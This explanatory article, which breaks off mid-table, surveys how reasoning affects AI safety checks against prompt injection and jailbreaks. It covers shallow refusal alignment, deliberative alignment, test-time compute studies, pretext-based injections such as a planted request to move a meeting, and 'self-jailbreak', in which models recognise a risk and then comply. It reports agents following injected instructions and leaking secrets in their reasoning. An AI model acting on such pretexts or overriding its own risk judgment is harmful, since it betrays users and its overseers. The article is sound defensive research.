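# Safety reasoning as a target of prompt injection, and what changes when the reasoning is removed

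## Reasoning before a refusal, and what removing it can mean

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that sell access to these models train them to refuse some requests. Many also run guard models, separate classifiers that label a request or reply as harmful or harmless. Early versions of both answered more or less immediately. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Before answering, a reasoning model generates a chain of thought, or "thinking", in which it breaks the task down and tries out approaches. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, this can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

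Given a doubtful request, a reasoning model may write out what the request seems to be for, which rule applies and whether the rule allows it before helping or declining. Some guard models also write an explanation, or rationale, before their verdict. Researchers still disagree about whether this makes a safety check harder to fool. Reasoning gives a model a chance to notice a trick, but it also gives an attacker more text to influence. In their survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that explicit reasoning gives attackers "additional insertion points".

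### Two kinds of attacker

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page of soup recipes. The page's owner has added a line, in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to end every summary with praise for a certain brand of stock cube. If the assistant complies, a prompt injection has succeeded. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines the attack as instructions placed in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. The attacker is the page's owner, a third party, and the user probably never sees the line.

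Prompt injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can open files, send mail or run commands. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes an email with hidden instructions for the agent summarising it to send out a firm's recent internal messages. Hidden instructions on a public page can reach every agent that reads the page, so the attacker need not pick a victim. A line ordering the model to drop its instructions is no longer typical of the attacks that work. OpenAI finds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which deceives people by giving them a plausible reason to comply.

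In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For example, a publisher's chatbot may have learned never to give away the endings of the publisher's detective novels. A reader claims to be proofreading the last chapter and asks the chatbot to confirm the murderer's name. The reader is trying to talk the model out of a rule, and nobody has tampered with any document.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that jailbreaks mostly aim at content that is harmful to the public, while prompt injections target particular users, by leaking their data or changing their files. A safety check against jailbreaks has to decide whether the request is acceptable, but an injected request may be ordinary, so the check has to work out whose instruction it is. Wang and colleagues also apply "prompt injection" to malicious instructions that arrive as ordinary user input, but the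 narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes the two attackers.

### Refusing first and reasoning first

In the older design, the refusal happens in the first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models of the time on 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Refusal phrases like these prevented most harmful answers even in the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training. That model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but when the researchers forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase, the share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

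They then looked for the place where safety training had left its mark. For a request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, they computed at each position $k$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

a measure of how far the safety-trained model and its base version disagree about the next token, given the answer so far. The disagreement was large over the first few tokens and small after them. Qi and colleagues named this shallow safety alignment. Its weakness is easy to state: once a reply has begun as something other than a refusal, little holds the rest of it back. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the aligned models' rate of harmful output climbed from near zero to over 50%.

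Those models are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety alignment in current language models as shallow. It proposes training models to replace the stock refusal with a short written assessment that ends in an explicit decision, which then determines the reply. Measured in the same way, the effect of this training spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method applies the idea to reasoning models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it as training a model to identify the relevant safety policies and reason over them before it responds.

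A little notation makes the new exposure visible. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, writes a guard that reasons first as a joint distribution over the reasoning $r$ and the verdict $y$, given an input $x$:

$$P(r, y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \; P(y \mid x, r).$$

The model generates the reasoning token by token, each token depending on the input and on the reasoning so far, and then draws its verdict in the light of both. The same expression fits a chat model that reasons before it refuses. Summing over all the reasoning the model might have produced gives the chance of each verdict:

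$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r).$$

An attacker who controls part of $x$ can therefore change the verdict directly, or indirectly by changing which $r$ the model is likely to write. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model refuses 99% of the time when its reasoning concludes that a request is harmful, and 5% of the time when it concludes otherwise. If a plainly harmful request leads to the first conclusion in 95% of runs, the model refuses about 94% of the time. If a disguised version leads to that conclusion in only 40% of runs, refusals drop to about 43%, even though the model acts on its conclusions as before.

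The more $y$ depends on $r$, the more this matters in practice. Na points out that reasoning generated from $x$ adds no information about the right verdict beyond what $x$ contains, and can help only by making the verdict easier to compute. If a model would reach the same verdict whatever it wrote, an attacker gains nothing by manipulating the reasoning, and a defender can delete it without loss. Experiments are needed to find where in the reasoning a model settles on a refusal.

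### Four changes that go by one name

Engineers and researchers describe a check as working "without reasoning" in at least four situations, and the four have little in common technically.

The simplest way to remove the reasoning is to switch off the acting model's thinking. The model keeps the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) but goes from $x$ to $y$ with no $r$ in between. Some OpenAI models accept a reasoning effort of "none". According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, developers can turn thinking off in Claude Sonnet 5, and in Claude Opus 5 except at its two highest effort levels, but the newer Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reject the request. Even with thinking on, the adaptive mode that these models use may skip it when a request looks simple, so a test "with thinking" can include cases without any.

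A classifier can also be label-only, meaning it gives a verdict without a rationale. Na trained two matched versions of a classifier on 127,465 examples, each containing a reasoning trace and a verdict. One version learned to write the trace and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. The label-only version has its own weights and never learned to depend on a rationale, unlike a model with its thinking switched off.

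Reasoning can also be withheld, so that an agent reasons as usual but the classifier that judges its actions can't read the reasoning. Anthropic built the permission check for Claude Code, its programming agent, this way, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "reasoning-blind by design". The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The product still relies on reasoning in another sense, because the classifier reasons at length about any action that its quick first pass has flagged.

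Finally, a company can keep the reasoning but hide it from outsiders. No setting in Anthropic's interface returns Claude's raw chain of thought; developers get a summary or an empty field. OpenAI also offers only summaries. Hiding the reasoning leaves $P(r, y \mid x)$ unchanged and affects only what an attacker can learn by watching. Companies have always had other motives besides robustness. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's 2024 explanation, which lists user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons. For gpt-oss, a family of models whose raw reasoning is open to the developers who run them, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises against showing that reasoning to end users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions. Anthropic encrypts Claude's thinking to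 stop rivals from training models on it, and has had to tighten this protection because users could still get Claude to print the hidden text.

Evidence about one of these changes does not apply to the others. If a label-only classifier matches one that writes rationales, the comparison is between two classifiers with different training. It does not show how well an acting model works when it has learned to use its thinking and suddenly loses it. If a classifier improves when it can no longer read the agent's prose, this may be partly because it has less to read, as Anthropic suspects. A test of hiding the reasoning would have to keep the model the same and vary only what the attacker can see.

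### Counting attacks and errors

Researchers report attack success in two ways, which can give very different figures for the same model. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of test situations in which at least one attempt succeeds. The rate per scenario matters more when an attacker can keep trying and a single success does the damage.

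If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after ten attempts, 39% after a hundred and 92% after five hundred. Rates of this size are realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times and breached every model, at rates from 0.5% for the most robust to 8.5% for the least.

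Real attempts are seldom independent, though, and the formula can be far off. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer. With thinking on, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula with $k = 200$ gives a 66% chance of at least one success per scenario, so the attacker should have succeeded in about nine of the 14. It succeeded in only one, which accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. More generally, when scenarios differ in difficulty, using the average rate overstates how many will have a successful attack, because $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens out as $p$ grows. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, since later attempts then succeed more often than the first one would suggest.

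Classifiers need a second set of measures, because one that blocks every action stops every attack but is useless. The counts below are invented and assume 10,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the check lets through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share it catches, 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even at this low rate, more than half of the 189 blocked actions were harmless, because harmless actions are far more common than harmful ones. Someone whose work keeps stopping for no reason may well switch the check off.

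Reducing one of the two error rates tends to raise the other. Most classifiers compute a score and block whatever exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless work. Comparing two checks therefore means little if one is just stricter. Na addresses this by holding the false-positive rate at a small fixed value and comparing recall there, which is closer to the choice an operator faces.

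### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All of these figures depend on which attacks the testers used. The easy method is to replay attacks that worked on earlier models. Jain, Hartmann and Li note in *Adaptive Adversaries* that most safety benchmarks still draw on pools of attacks fixed before the evaluation starts. An adaptive attacker instead looks at how the target responds, revises the attack and tries again.

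Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success near zero. The tests ran the same attack loop with four kinds of attacker: programs that follow the model's gradients, programs that learn by reinforcement, programs that mutate and select candidate texts, and more than 500 people in an online contest. Attack success rose above 90% against most of the defences. Two defences that mark off trusted text or repeat the user's request let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's stock injections but over 95% of the adaptive ones. Attack success against a model trained to resist injection rose from 2% to 96%. On a subset of cases attempted by both people and software, the automated search broke 69%, while the human contestants collectively broke all of them.

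Testing on a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because its designers have often trained or tuned it on those attacks or similar ones. A low attack success rate may then show only that the defence recognises old attacks. In many fields, a system overfitted to known cases still does some good on new ones, but overfitting is a more serious problem in security because attackers look for whatever the known cases left out.

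A check with no reasoning to corrupt can still be easy to beat. Three of the defences were injection detectors built on BERT, a small and older type of language model, and they return a label with no rationale. Adaptive attacks got past two of them more than 90% of the time and past the third 71% of the time. However, the researchers gave the automated attacker each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. What an attacker can see is part of the test conditions, and visible reasoning would give it more information than a score.

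Adaptive tests are also biased, in the attacker's favour. Anthropic calls its version deliberately permissive because the attacker can practise on the exact test scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. The resulting rates are therefore better for comparing systems than for predicting how often real users will be harmed. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker trained against earlier models and then reused its attacks on newer ones. Reusing attacks this way could distort a comparison of the same model with thinking on and off. Attacks developed with thinking on may fail with it off merely because they were tailored to the other setting, so a fair test has to let the attacker adapt to each setting separately.

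## OpenAI's test of longer thinking and its repeat on open models

The best evidence that reasoning strengthens a safety check comes from two pieces of work by OpenAI. In December 2024, the company described how it had trained o1 to apply written safety policies in its chain of thought. A month later, it reported that o1 models became harder to attack the longer they thought. The models are now long obsolete, but researchers have kept trying to repeat these results, explain them or find their limits.

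### Teaching a model the policy itself

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes models' mistakes to two features of earlier safety training. The models had to answer immediately, even when a request was tricky, and they never saw the rules they were meant to follow. Developers had used written policies only to decide which example answers to reward, so the models had to infer the rules from those examples.

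Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then collects safety-related prompts and adds the relevant part of the policy to each. A reasoning model, rather than a human, writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A scoring model that can also consult the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The model can now produce this kind of reasoning only if it has learned what the policy says and when it applies. Finally, OpenAI trains the model on further prompts with reinforcement learning, using the scoring model to reward it for complying with the policy.

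OpenAI's sample chain of thought shows the kind of reasoning the company hoped for. A user had encoded a request for help with hiding payments from the police, apparently to get it past the model. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the text, identified the attempt to trick it, cited the rule against helping people break the law, and refused. A model that has to refuse in its first few words can't work through these steps first.

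In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. On a difficult set of prohibited requests, GPT-4o avoided unsafe output 71.3% of the time and o1 92%. o1 also complied slightly more often with harmless requests that sound dangerous (94% against 92.4%), which suggests that its higher safety score did not come from refusing more requests in general. The gap was widest when the system's instructions told a maths tutor not to give away the answer and the user tried to trick it into doing so, which GPT-4o resisted in 33% of cases and o1 in 95%. o1 did worse in one test, where the system's instructions banned a certain phrase and a developer's message tried to trick the model into using it. GPT-4o resisted 82% of the time and o1 only 70%.

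These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. o1 also differed from GPT-4o in general training and ability, and OpenAI had specifically taught it to put the system's instructions above the user's, which is what the tutor test measures. The jailbreaks also favoured o1. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had essentially designed them against models without deliberative alignment, so we should expect new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought.

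### Varying only the thinking time

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test on o1-preview and o1-mini, keeping each model the same and varying how long it thought. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks and, except in the image tests, did not specifically prompt them to think about security.

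Many of the tasks were deliberately artificial. In one group, the model received a maths problem and a block of text it was told to ignore. The attacker used this text to try to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. A real attacker would have no reason to do this, but it is clear whether the attack has worked. In another task, a simple prompt injection, the model had to answer a question from a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word instead.

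Some attacks filled the block with a long run of examples, exploiting a model's tendency to continue a pattern. In another, the attacker was a language model that had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. The researchers also tried an unrealistically powerful attack that used the target model's weights to optimise the input directly.

On the maths tasks, attacks succeeded more often as the attacker supplied more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate approached zero as the model thought longer. Longer thinking also reduced the success rate of the web-page injections to zero in most settings. It helped against the attacker with access to the weights in nearly all tasks, although that attacker could still succeed by controlling enough of the input.

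The attack success rate sometimes rose before it fell as the model did more thinking. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low levels of thinking, succeeded more often with a little more, and then succeeded less often as thinking increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first lacked the computation to carry out the attacker's instruction. Reasoning makes a model better at whatever it is doing, including following an injected instruction, so a small increase in thinking can help the attacker.

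The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without telling them which level they faced. The testers looked for prompts that made the model break OpenAI's content policies and collected 20 successful ones for each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels.

| Thinking level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
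| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Human attackers needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level of thinking and nearly 23 at the highest. Each average rests on only 20 successes, so the differences between the middle levels mean little. Longer thinking slowed the attackers but did not come close to stopping them. Even at the highest level, about 4.4% of attempts succeeded, and at that rate a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time.

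### Where longer thinking did not help

Zaremba and colleagues name four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must separate the parts of its input so that it can tell instructions from data, a safety policy must exist, the model must know the policy, and it must apply the policy to cases unlike those it saw in training. The last condition is the only one they claim thinking time helps with. They compare the model to a judge, who may decide better with more time but can't repair a badly drafted law.

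Ambiguous policies were the main exception. Against 35 known jailbreaks, applied to 60 prohibited requests, o1 models became more robust almost steadily as they thought longer, even when the researchers scored only the worst tenth of the answers. But when the automated attacker could reword similar requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Many of the requests were for information with both innocent and harmful uses, so once the wording no longer revealed a harmful purpose, answering might not break OpenAI's policy. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between the policy and the automated grader, which still judged each answer against the original request.

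On the maths tasks, the same adaptive attacker became less successful as the model thought longer, which counts against the idea that the results differed because some attacks were fixed and others adaptive. The researchers' explanation is therefore probably right, but it is not very reassuring, because real policies on harmful content contain many borderline cases, and the attack success rates that approach zero come from tasks without any.

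Images were another weak spot, although longer thinking made the version of o1 with vision somewhat more accurate on pictures that an attacker had subtly altered. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attacks still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of thinking shown, compared with 46% at the outset. They argue that a safety instruction helps only if the model can still follow instructions when processing the attacked input.

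To test this, the researchers took three image-reading models that had received little, moderate or extensive training on attacked images. They gave each model a picture containing injected text, and an algorithm with access to the model's weights adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat that text. They then added an instruction to disregard any text in the picture. The instruction made the best-trained model much harder to attack and had little effect on the middle one, while the attack on the least-trained model succeeded sooner. This experiment tested a safety instruction rather than longer reasoning, but in another experiment a reasoning model gained little robustness from thinking longer until the researchers had hardened its image-processing component. On this evidence, reasoning adds to a model's existing robustness but can't replace it.

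Zaremba and colleagues also found attacks on the thinking itself. One, which tried to make the model think less, worked well against o1-mini but less well against o1-preview. A defender can at least watch for unusually short reasoning. The extreme case is skipping the reasoning altogether. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong but Brittle* that when open models have learned safety in the reasoning stage, skipping that stage can remove most of their refusals. Deliberative alignment suggests a possible reason, since OpenAI starts from a model trained to be helpful without any safety data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* also traces unsafe behaviour that remains after this training to the base model.

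At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping", where the model gets stuck in unproductive loops that an attacker might cause deliberately. The long reasoning may not be what lets the attacks through, because an input that confuses the model could both lengthen its reasoning and make the attack succeed. Either way, an operator can't assume that a particular decision is safe because the model spent a long time on it.

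### The repeat on twelve open models

OpenAI's models were closed, and the company gave few details of how it had lengthened their thinking. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including models from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families.

Wu and colleagues controlled the length of the reasoning with budget forcing, which sets a target length in tokens. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning stage and a cue for the final answer. If the model starts to finish early, the software leaves out the marker and adds the word "Wait", which encourages the model to continue. They varied the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

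The largest improvement the researchers highlight against prompt injection was in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. It ignored about 35% of the injected instructions with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. The researchers also tested an attack OpenAI had not studied, prompt extraction, in which a user tries to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret in about 60% of cases at the smallest budget and 80% at the largest, and most of the other models improved too.

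Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are inherently ambiguous, as OpenAI had found. But in the injection tests, the prompt explicitly told the model not to follow instructions in the data, so a model with time to reread the prompt would find a clear rule.

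Part of the gains may come from how badly models perform with very small budgets. A hundred tokens is only a few sentences, and a model trained to reason at length may do poorly when the software cuts it off partway through. The attacks were also simple and did not adapt to the models' responses. Even so, the repeat shows that OpenAI's result against injection was not limited to its own models or its own way of extending their thinking.

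### What changes when the reasoning is exposed

Wu and colleagues first judged each model by its final answer, as OpenAI had. They then scored the reasoning instead, counting a failure if malicious content appeared anywhere in it, whatever the final answer. By this measure the trend reversed, and robustness fell as the reasoning got longer. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness against injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000, and its robustness against prompt extraction dropped by roughly 60%. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by between 20% and 40%.

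The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attacks, with each token counting as another attempt. A harmful token stays in the chain as it grows, so the chance that one has appeared can never go down. If each token also carries a risk of at least $p$, given that nothing harmful has appeared so far, the chance after $L$ tokens is at least $1 - (1-p)^L$. If the risk is one in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% after 100 tokens, 9.5% after 1,000 and 80% after 16,000. Real chains may not carry such a steady risk. A model that has firmly decided to ignore an injected instruction may never return to it, in which case the risk per token falls towards zero and the total levels off.

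The final answer is different because the model can correct itself. It may start to carry out an injected instruction, then stop a few hundred tokens later and answer the user's question properly. This counts as a success if only the answer is scored, but as a failure if the whole chain is. The downward direction of the second trend is therefore built into the scoring, but the experiment shows how steep the decline can be.

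Whether the decline does harm depends on the attacker's goal. Wu and colleagues consider it a minor concern for ordinary prompt injection, where the attacker needs to change the model's output and gains little from affecting only its reasoning. In prompt extraction, however, a secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the answer withholds it. Harmful instructions are also just as usable in visible reasoning as in the answer.

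The experiment did not test an attacker who reads the model's reasoning and uses it to improve the next attempt. Such an attacker might do better than in these results. Hiding the reasoning removes that advantage and prevents direct leaks, but two problems remain.

One risk arises when a model can act while it is still reasoning. Many models now call tools (search engines, databases and other software) in the middle of a chain of thought, and a harmful call takes effect immediately, even if the model later decides against it. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make calls inside their reasoning. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the robustness of Phi-4-reasoning to injected calls fell from 100% to about 87%. This evidence is preliminary because the models had no real tools, but hiding the reasoning text would not have changed the outcome.

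The other problem is that hidden reasoning can leak. Wu and colleagues cite a contest in which participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their chains of thought. Each model did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Tests from 2026

Newer work supports the claim that reasoning helps, particularly when the danger is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examines requests whose harmful meaning becomes clear only when a model combines separate pieces of a long input. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b responded safely in 27.0% of cases at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning but brought less than half the gain of going from low to medium. At low effort, the model did worst on the cases that took the most steps to piece together.

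This result is compatible with the flat results that Wu and colleagues got on harmful requests, because the two tests made different demands. Their requests were openly harmful, so the model only had to decide whether to refuse, and additional reasoning had little to uncover. With the long inputs, the model first had to work out what the user was asking for, a task well suited to reasoning.

Persistent pressure is harder to resist. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than ordinary instruction-trained models, but misleading suggestions worked against all nine. Half of the failures came from self-doubt or giving in to social pressure. Long reasoning also made the models overconfident, so a defence that relies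 on a model's confidence in its answers failed for them, although it works for models without reasoning.

Whether a model writes out its reasoning also seems to matter. Some experimental models reason in a small number of internal numerical states instead of text. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that these models are generally more vulnerable than models with a written chain of thought, and suggests that a longer written chain gives a model more opportunity to reconsider an early misleading signal.

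*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) gives the clearest counter-example, which involves agents. Turning on thinking in the model Qwen-Flash made prompt injections more successful in nearly every setting, and the success rate of one type of attack rose from 33% to 66% on banking tasks. The paper attributes this to reasoning making the model better at carrying out complicated injected goals but no better at recognising them as malicious. OpenAI had seen a mild form of this in its maths tasks, where a little thinking helped the attacker before more thinking helped the defence. Competence may matter more in agent tasks because they take many steps, and attack success is not guaranteed to fall eventually as thinking increases.

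Thinking also changes when an agent decides whether to follow an injection. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in outcomes is already determined once the agent has read the injection, before it starts to reason. With the other sampling settings held constant, turning thinking on lowered that share by 24 percentage points, though the size of the effect depended on the attack. In most of the runs that ended in compliance, and nearly half of those that ended in resistance, the agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning and decided only later.

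## Requests that lead a model to weigh whether it should comply

An agent that finds a request on a web page can consider, before acting, who gave the instruction or whether it seems reasonable. An attacker has far more influence over the answer to the second question.

### Moving a meeting

Suppose a user asks an assistant which room Thursday's project meeting is in. The assistant opens the team's web page and finds the room number, along with a request for AI assistants to move the meeting from two o'clock to four because the room is double-booked.

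An assistant can quickly decide what to do by checking who gave the instruction. The line came from a web page, and the user asked only for a room number. The assistant gives the number, mentions the notice about the double booking and does not change the calendar. The user can then ask for the change if the notice is true, and has lost only a few seconds if it is false.

If the assistant instead considers whether the instruction is reasonable, it will find several sensible reasons to comply. Rooms do get double-booked, moving a meeting by two hours is easy to undo, and the user would presumably rather not walk in on somebody else's meeting. So the assistant moves the meeting. But it could not check whether the room was double-booked, and someone who wanted the user to miss the meeting would have given the same explanation.

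When an assistant lists reasons for and against following a line of text on a page, it has already treated the line as something it might have to obey. Text on a page is normally information that the assistant uses to do what the user asked. Any justification the text gives for obeying it matters only once the assistant regards the text as a possible instruction, and the attacker writes that justification. The assistant may still decline, but if it declines because the pretext was weak, a better pretext may work.

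Suppose the assistant treats injected text as a possible instruction with probability $s$, and then accepts a pretext $m$ with probability $g(m)$. The chance that it acts on the text is

$$s \cdot g(m) \le s.$$

An attacker can try many pretexts and keep the best. If $s$ is 20% and the best pretext works 60% of the time, the attack succeeds 12% of the time. If the developer reduces $s$ to 2%, the same pretext succeeds 1.2% of the time, and even a perfect one succeeds only 2% of the time. These numbers are invented, and treating $s$ as fixed is optimistic because attackers also disguise where their text comes from.

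The source of an instruction is not always obvious, either. If the user had asked the assistant to make the calendar match the team's page, moving the meeting would be right because the user authorised it, whether or not the assistant found the double booking convincing. A classifier that checks an agent's actions can also misjudge what the user authorised. The assistant has to judge the source of a text by how it arrived and ignore any claims in it about its author, so it should treat a line on a web page as web content even if the line is signed by the user's manager.

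Developers' own rules give priority to an instruction's source. Anthropic says its model Claude works for three kinds of "principal": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. The owner of a web page is not among them. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the equivalent rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guide to how its models should behave. By default, instructions inside quoted text or a tool's output count as information, and a moral or logical argument can't override an instruction from a higher authority.

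### Pretexts in practice

Damianakis and Psounis divide a model's handling of an instruction into six decisions. In one, the model attributes the text to a source, and in another it weighs the reasons for complying. They classify attacks by the decision each is meant to influence. The division is a simplified description of behaviour, and they do not claim that models contain six corresponding parts.

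They compared 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks with 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Social engineering appeared in 29% of the benchmark templates and 67% of the competition ones. Formatting that imitates a trusted source appeared in 35% and 76%, respectively. People facing a live defence evidently worked on both disguising the source and supplying a pretext.

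These figures describe how people built their attacks, not which ones worked. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions in the competition data succeeded. In a small, separate set of 13 publicly disclosed incidents, Damianakis and Psounis found social engineering in just two. This is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's view that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. The difference may be partly due to definitions, since OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes all prompt injection as a type of social engineering.

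In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring what a pretext adds. They placed injections in copies of six popular websites and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. They tested six models, each on 630 combinations of task and injection. Overall, 25% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, so the ability to reason did not by itself determine how well a model resisted.

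Each injection combined one of seven persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority, with one of five ways of manipulating a language model. Each manipulation method had 756 runs. Telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded 110 times (15%), while text that laid out a series of reasoning steps succeeded 226 times (30%). The experiment can't show that models are more susceptible to reasoning than to commands, because even the blunt commands came with a persuasion technique, and the "reasoning steps" were largely a list of things to do. The most successful method, at 31%, was to append a fixed string of text that gives the model no reason to comply.

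Fitting the pretext to the user's task made a clearer difference. For the two tasks where agents had been most vulnerable, Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the injected text so that it referred to the user's request. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 out of 210 on a food-delivery task. The researchers warn against generalising from such a small sample. Still, the rewording gave the attacker no more authority, so an agent that judged instructions by their source should have responded the same way to both versions.

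No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of injected text inviting a model to deliberate rather than commanding it. A clean test would keep the request and its stated purpose, length and position on the page the same in both versions, and would let the attacker adapt to each version separately. For now, the claim that an invitation to deliberate is itself dangerous rests on the argument from the meeting example and on indirect evidence.

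*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) describes the usual expectation that a reasoning model will analyse an injected command, recognise it as an anomaly and reject it. That may work when the command looks out of place, but a command with a well-fitted pretext doesn't. *ReasAlign* (2026) instead trains a model to reason about where an instruction came from. To create training examples, it shows a model which part of the input is the injection and has it write out reasoning that keeps to the user's original instruction. A model that reasons this way doesn't need to decide whether the injected request is a good idea, but it can still go wrong if the injected text passes for something it trusts, such as its own earlier reasoning.

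### Recognising a risk and complying anyway

In a jailbreak, the request comes from the user, so knowing the source does little to help a model decide whether to comply. Several studies have found models that recognize that a request is dangerous and then reason their way to fulfilling it.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-jailbreak. The researchers gave reasoning models 2,000 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and divided each chain of thought into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it and choosing how to respond. One language model judged whether the final answer was harmful, and another judged whether the reasoning had identified the risk. The researchers classed a harmful answer as a recognition failure if the model hadn't noticed the risk, and as a self-jailbreak if it had noticed the risk but later overrode its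 own judgment.

Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers the researchers analysed, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. They read chains of thought by hand and distinguished three types. The shares below are ranges across five models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families.

| Type | How the model gets to a harmful answer | Share of self-jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | It assumes that adding a disclaimer makes the answer acceptable | 57–59% |
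| Benign reframing | It reinterprets the request as innocent, for example as a student's question | 37–41% |
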